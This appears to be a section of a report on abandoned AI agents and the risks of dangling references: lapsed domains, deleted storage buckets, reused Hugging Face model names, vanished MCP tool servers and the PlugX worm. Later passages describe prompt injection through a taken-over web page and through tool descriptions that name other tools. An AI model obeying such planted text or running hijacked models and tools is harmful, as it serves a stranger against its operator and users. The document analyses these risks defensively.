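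Eight months after the .mobi server's old domain lapsed, and years after the server moved, more than 100,000 systems were still using the old address. Most of them probably had operators who had overlooked one setting. The Open Source Security podcast episode *Researchers took over .MOBI TLD* (2024) calls the story "a bit sensational" and says it probably couldn't be turned into a good attack. An attacker with a false certificate would still have to lure people to a .mobi site or intercept their traffic, but the experiment's measure of neglect doesn't depend on whether the attack would work.

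### Storage that other people still read

Amazon's S3 storage keeps customers' files in "buckets", each with a unique name. After an owner deleted a bucket, another customer could register a new one with the same name. In November 2024, for *8 Million Requests Later*, watchTowr Labs began searching for references to missing buckets that governments, large companies, technology firms and major open-source projects had once used. It found about 150, registered them and recorded who requested which files. The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months, and the project cost a little over $400.

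The requests were for software updates, ready-made programs, images of whole virtual machines, and templates for setting up cloud accounts. They came from NASA, banks, universities and military networks, among others. A 2012 security advisory on the website of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, linked to a patch in a bucket that no longer existed. CISA removed the link after watchTowr reported it.

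Eight million requests could have come from a small number of machines. A server that retries once a minute makes 86,400 requests in 60 days, so fewer than a hundred such servers could produce the total, although the variety of networks makes that unlikely. A request also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a program that checks signatures will reject a replaced file. watchTowr Labs described one of its own finds, the former update address of an antivirus company's Linux software, as sloppy but perhaps not a disaster. watchTowr chose important targets, so its results can't be used to estimate how common abandoned buckets are in general.

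Automatic updates help an abandoned agent's server keep running longer, but they also expose it to this kind of takeover. An active operator might read that a supplier had closed and remove its address from the settings, but on an unattended server the address stays until the machine stops.

### The domain of a failed company

Many online services let a company's employees use "Sign in with Google", which gives the service each person's email address and the company's domain. Ayrey points out in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw* that neither changes when someone else buys the domain. The new owner can recreate a former employee's address and sign in as that person.

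Ayrey, of Truffle Security, tested this by buying the domain of one failed start-up. He got into former employees' accounts on ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and into HR systems that held social security numbers. He could not read the company's old email, because a recreated mailbox starts empty.

Ayrey also found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale. From that number he estimated that more than 10 million accounts could be at risk, assuming that each start-up had ten employees over its life and used ten services. These averages are guesses. He also says that half of start-ups use Google for email, which would cut the estimate to about 5 million, though some of the remaining accounts may be vulnerable through password resets. Services will also have closed many of the accounts for non-payment. The method worked in the single test, but one test cannot establish how often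 it would work.

Google and the services disagree about who should fix the problem. A Google spokesperson told Candid.Technology that customers should close out their domains properly, and that services should rely on a unique identifier Google sends for each user. Ayrey replies that the identifier isn't stable enough. He quotes an engineer at a large technology company who said that it changed in about 0.04% of logins, or hundreds of users in a week. Google declined to fix the flaw in October 2024, but reopened the case that December and paid Ayrey $1,337. Its advice to customers also requires someone at the failed company to close the domain, and the staff may have left by then.

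Someone who registers an abandoned agent's lapsed domain can gain access to both the accounts the agent worked through and the website where its operator controlled it. In the first billing timeline, the bicycle shop's domain name lapses eight months after the agent stops. Whoever registers the name next can receive mail sent to the dead woman's address, including password-reset messages from the shop and payment services. The payment account may still hold money. Ayrey recommends that services require a second check, such as a code sent by text message, before they reset a password. That would probably stop the new registrant.

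### Leftover credentials

A domain has one owner at a time, but several people can use the same token at once. A thief who copies an agent's token can use it while the agent keeps running, and the service may record both as the same user. If the token expires only after a period of disuse, the thief can also keep it valid by using it every few months.

If an agent's last recorded action is later than the date its company retired it, either the agent is still running or someone else is using its credentials. A dormant agent should have no activity, so an intruder is easy to spot if anyone checks the log.

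Criminals also leave behind access that still works. *Backdooring Your Backdoors* (watchTowr Labs, 2025) examines web shells, small programs that an intruder leaves on a hacked web server to control it later. Some web shells contained a second back door, hidden by their developer, that reported each installation to the developer's own domain. watchTowr collected old web shells and bought more than 40 of the lapsed domains they reported to, at about $20 each.

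More than 4,000 compromised systems contacted these domains, including four government systems, one of them at the Federal High Court of Nigeria. One type of web shell accounted for over 3,900 of the compromised websites. Another type sent its own password, so whoever installed it had unknowingly given the domain's new owner access to the shell. watchTowr logged the requests but sent no commands, and later gave the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors hacked systems.

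These back doors may not have been abandoned. The most common type sent its report when someone's browser opened the infected page, so the 3,900 are sites that people were still visiting. Some of those visitors may have been the original intruders. The domain had clearly been abandoned, and with it the ability to control access that other people had stolen.

### PlugX, a worm without its makers

A version of PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, is probably the closest case on record to self-spreading software that outlived its operators. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop this version. It copies itself to any USB stick plugged into an infected computer and spreads when somebody opens the stick on another one.

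*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) dates one of the PlugX worm's files to July 2020. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023) reports an outbreak in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and later infections in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. The samples Szappanos studied all contacted the same IP address for commands.

By September 2023, no server was responding at that address. Aimé and Meslay, who worked for the French security company Sekoia, obtained the address for $7 and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. SecurityWeek suggests that the worm's makers gave up the server because the worm had spread to more machines than they could manage. It is not known when they left, but the worm kept contacting the address for at least ten more months, until the French authorities began deleting it on 18 July 2024, according to Security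 Affairs.

| What investigators counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses that called in the first six months | More than 2.5 million, in over 170 countries |
| Addresses that called on a typical day | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| American addresses that called after September 2023 | At least 45,000 |
| Addresses that received a clean-up command through Sekoia's system | 5,539 |
| American computers and networks that the FBI cleaned | About 4,258 |

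The first two figures come from Aimé and Meslay, and the third from Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The fourth comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, and the last from the Department of Justice.

The daily figure is the best guide to the worm's size. The worm didn't give its victims identifying numbers, so Sekoia could count only IP addresses. A home connection may get a new address every few days, so a six-month count includes many machines more than once. But an office with 50 infected computers may show up as one address. SecurityWeek reports that the worm was spreading at 20,000 infections a day. At that rate it would have doubled in five days unless almost as many infections ended each day, so changing addresses probably explain much of the apparent growth.

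Because Sekoia controlled the address, it could remove the worm from infected computers. PlugX has a self-delete command, which a single reply from the server could trigger. This method left the USB sticks infected, so they could reinfect the computer. A second method also cleaned the stick, but only if it was plugged in at the time, and it had to alter files on the owner's drive. The campaign mostly used the first method.

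Sending commands to strangers' computers is legally risky even when done to help them, so Sekoia let each country's authorities decide. Of the 34 countries that asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in a clean-up and ten carried one out. The FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. Even if the clean-up totals from the FBI and Sekoia's system don't overlap, they add up to fewer than 10,000, or about a tenth of the addresses that connected on a single day. The share of machines cleaned could be higher or lower because the counts are uncertain.

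PlugX used its victims' computers and electricity, so no missed payment could stop it, an advantage most agents lack. An agent that copied itself to rented servers would have to keep paying for each one, and it would also need an AI model.

The PlugX malware encrypted its messages but had no reliable way to check who was sending commands, so it ran commands from whoever controlled the address it contacted. Aimé and Meslay note that someone able to intercept the traffic could also have sent it commands. An agent that follows whatever instructions it finds at a fixed web address has the same weakness.

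### Model names that someone else can claim

Agents add some new kinds of dangling reference, and the best-tested is the name of a downloadable AI model. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's own name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how, after an author deletes their account, a stranger can register the account name and upload a different model under the old name.

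Users may get no warning when a stranger takes over a model's name on Hugging Face. If the author deletes the account, requests for the model fail until somebody claims the name, which gives an attentive operator time to react. But if the author moves the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name, the redirect ends and those programs get the stranger's model instead.

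Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. In a test on each platform, Saraf and Balassiano claimed one such author's name and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model, the code gave them access to the environment where it ran. On Google's platform, that environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment.

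They also found such names in thousands of open-source projects, but this doesn't mean that anyone had attacked those projects or was still running them. An agent that already has its own copy of the model is safe until it downloads the model again, which might happen when its host moves it to a new machine.

Under these rules, deleting an account can create more danger than abandoning it. According to the forum reply quoted earlier, Hugging Face had no rule for releasing the names of inactive accounts, so a dead author's account name would stay taken. If the author had deleted the account, a stranger could take the name. Hugging Face could prevent this by never reissuing the name of an account that had published a model.

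### Vanished tools and untrusted pages

Agents also load tools that other people maintain. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. Its "servers" give agents functions such as searching a database or reading a calendar. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that an agent's settings files list these servers and stay on the computer when the agent isn't running. A local server also runs with the permissions of the user's account. If a stranger took over the source of such a server, an agent that fetched a new copy could give the stranger's code access to the user's files.

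Many tool servers on the internet go offline within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 reachable over the internet in May 2026, and tested several hundred of them. Of 464 servers that responded in one round, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later. Their addresses may remain in users' settings, but the study didn't look for agents that still used them. Many were short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms, where the platform usually owns the domain and decides whether another customer can have the old name. Some servers may also have been down only temporarily. The share that a stranger could take over is therefore probably much smaller than 41.6%.

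*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched four public registries of MCP tools for security flaws. The rate of flaws ranged from 1.2% in the best registry to 4.4% in the worst, which the study suggests may contain more poorly maintained servers. It did not measure how many servers had lost their maintainers.

The same study found that some tools' descriptions contain plain-English instructions for the model to use another named tool. For example, the description of a tool that lists emails includes an instruction to remove a message with a tool called "mark_email_as_handled". If the intended tool is missing and another add-on offers one with the same name, the agent may use the wrong one. An ordinary check for broken web links wouldn't find this problem.

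Models also make ordinary web pages more dangerous. If a stranger takes over a page that a script reads, the script will probably fail, but an AI model may treat a sentence there as an instruction, even if the page was never meant to give instructions. This weakness is known as prompt injection. If the bicycle shop's agent checks a defunct courier's website, the site's new owner could write that all the courier's customers are due a refund. A well-trained model should often ignore this, but the agent checks its mail 96 times a day and has no operator to notice if it fails to.

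There seem to be no published figures on how often agents visit domains that have lapsed and changed owners. The Pew study of vanished web pages gives only a rough sense of how many domains could be taken over, because a page can disappear while its domain stays with the same owner. An AI company with browsing agents could check the sites they visit against domain registration records and count the visits to domains that lapsed and changed owners.

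### How often criminals get there first

Researchers carried out nearly all the takeovers for which there are good numbers, but criminals use the method too. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, summarises a list by the security company Kaspersky of 12 major attacks in 2024 that reached victims through their software suppliers. In one, somebody hijacked an abandoned package in PyPI, the main public library of add-ons for the Python language. In another, malicious code came from polyfill, a service that many websites loaded code from, after its domain had changed hands. Two cases from a list of notable attacks are not enough to estimate how often criminals do this.

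The experiments can't give a rate either, because researchers could register only names that nobody had taken. Any bucket or domain that a criminal had already claimed would have been missing from watchTowr's sample. One of the web shells it examined reports to a domain that somebody, supposedly an advertising agency, still renews. watchTowr couldn't buy that domain, so it couldn't see how many hacked systems reported to it.

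Still, some valuable names went unclaimed for a long time. The .mobi address was available for about eight months, even though tens of thousands of systems contacted it within hours of its return. Some of the buckets had been missing for months or years. If criminals had been searching as systematically as watchTowr did, they would probably have taken at least the most useful names. This suggests that, at least until 2024, criminals took over fewer abandoned names than they could have. The search is repetitive and simple to automate, so AI agents may since have made it easier for everyone.

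A better study would start before the names lapsed, with a list of several thousand domains, storage buckets and package names that working software depends on. Researchers could then record which ones their owners gave up, how soon somebody claimed each one and what the new owner did with it. Many of the buyers would probably be dealers who put advertisements on old domains and don't know that software still contacts those domains.

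### Whether a takeover makes things worse

After a takeover, somebody can direct the agent again but may not intend to take responsibility for it. The original owner is also less able to protect users than before. Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* points out that a developer who loses an update address can no longer send users a fix. The developer may also be unable to find out who still uses the software or to warn those users.

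A friendly takeover removes the immediate danger but often leaves the neglected software unchanged. Amazon took over watchTowr's buckets, which prevented anyone else from using them for an attack, but the machines that requested updates from those buckets still got none. PlugX was unusual because the worm contained a command to delete itself, and because courts and police were willing to authorise using that command. Most agents have no such command, though a new owner of the page that supplies an agent's instructions could replace them with an order to stop. A researcher who did that without permission might be breaking the law.

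A hostile takeover can also change how long an agent lasts. A thief who empties the shop's payment account will attract complaints, and someone will probably shut the agent down within weeks. A thief who only wants to read customers' emails has a reason to keep the agent working normally and even to pay its overdue server bill. In the lifetime model, paying the bill removes the unpaid-bill hazard without making anyone more likely to notice the agent.

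The cheapest protection is to keep the domain. A .com name costs $10 to $20 a year, so the founders of a failed company could hold it for a decade for $100 to $200 and use that time to close the old accounts. An operator who has died can't renew it, and a family that doesn't know about the agent has little reason to keep paying for the web address of a closed shop.
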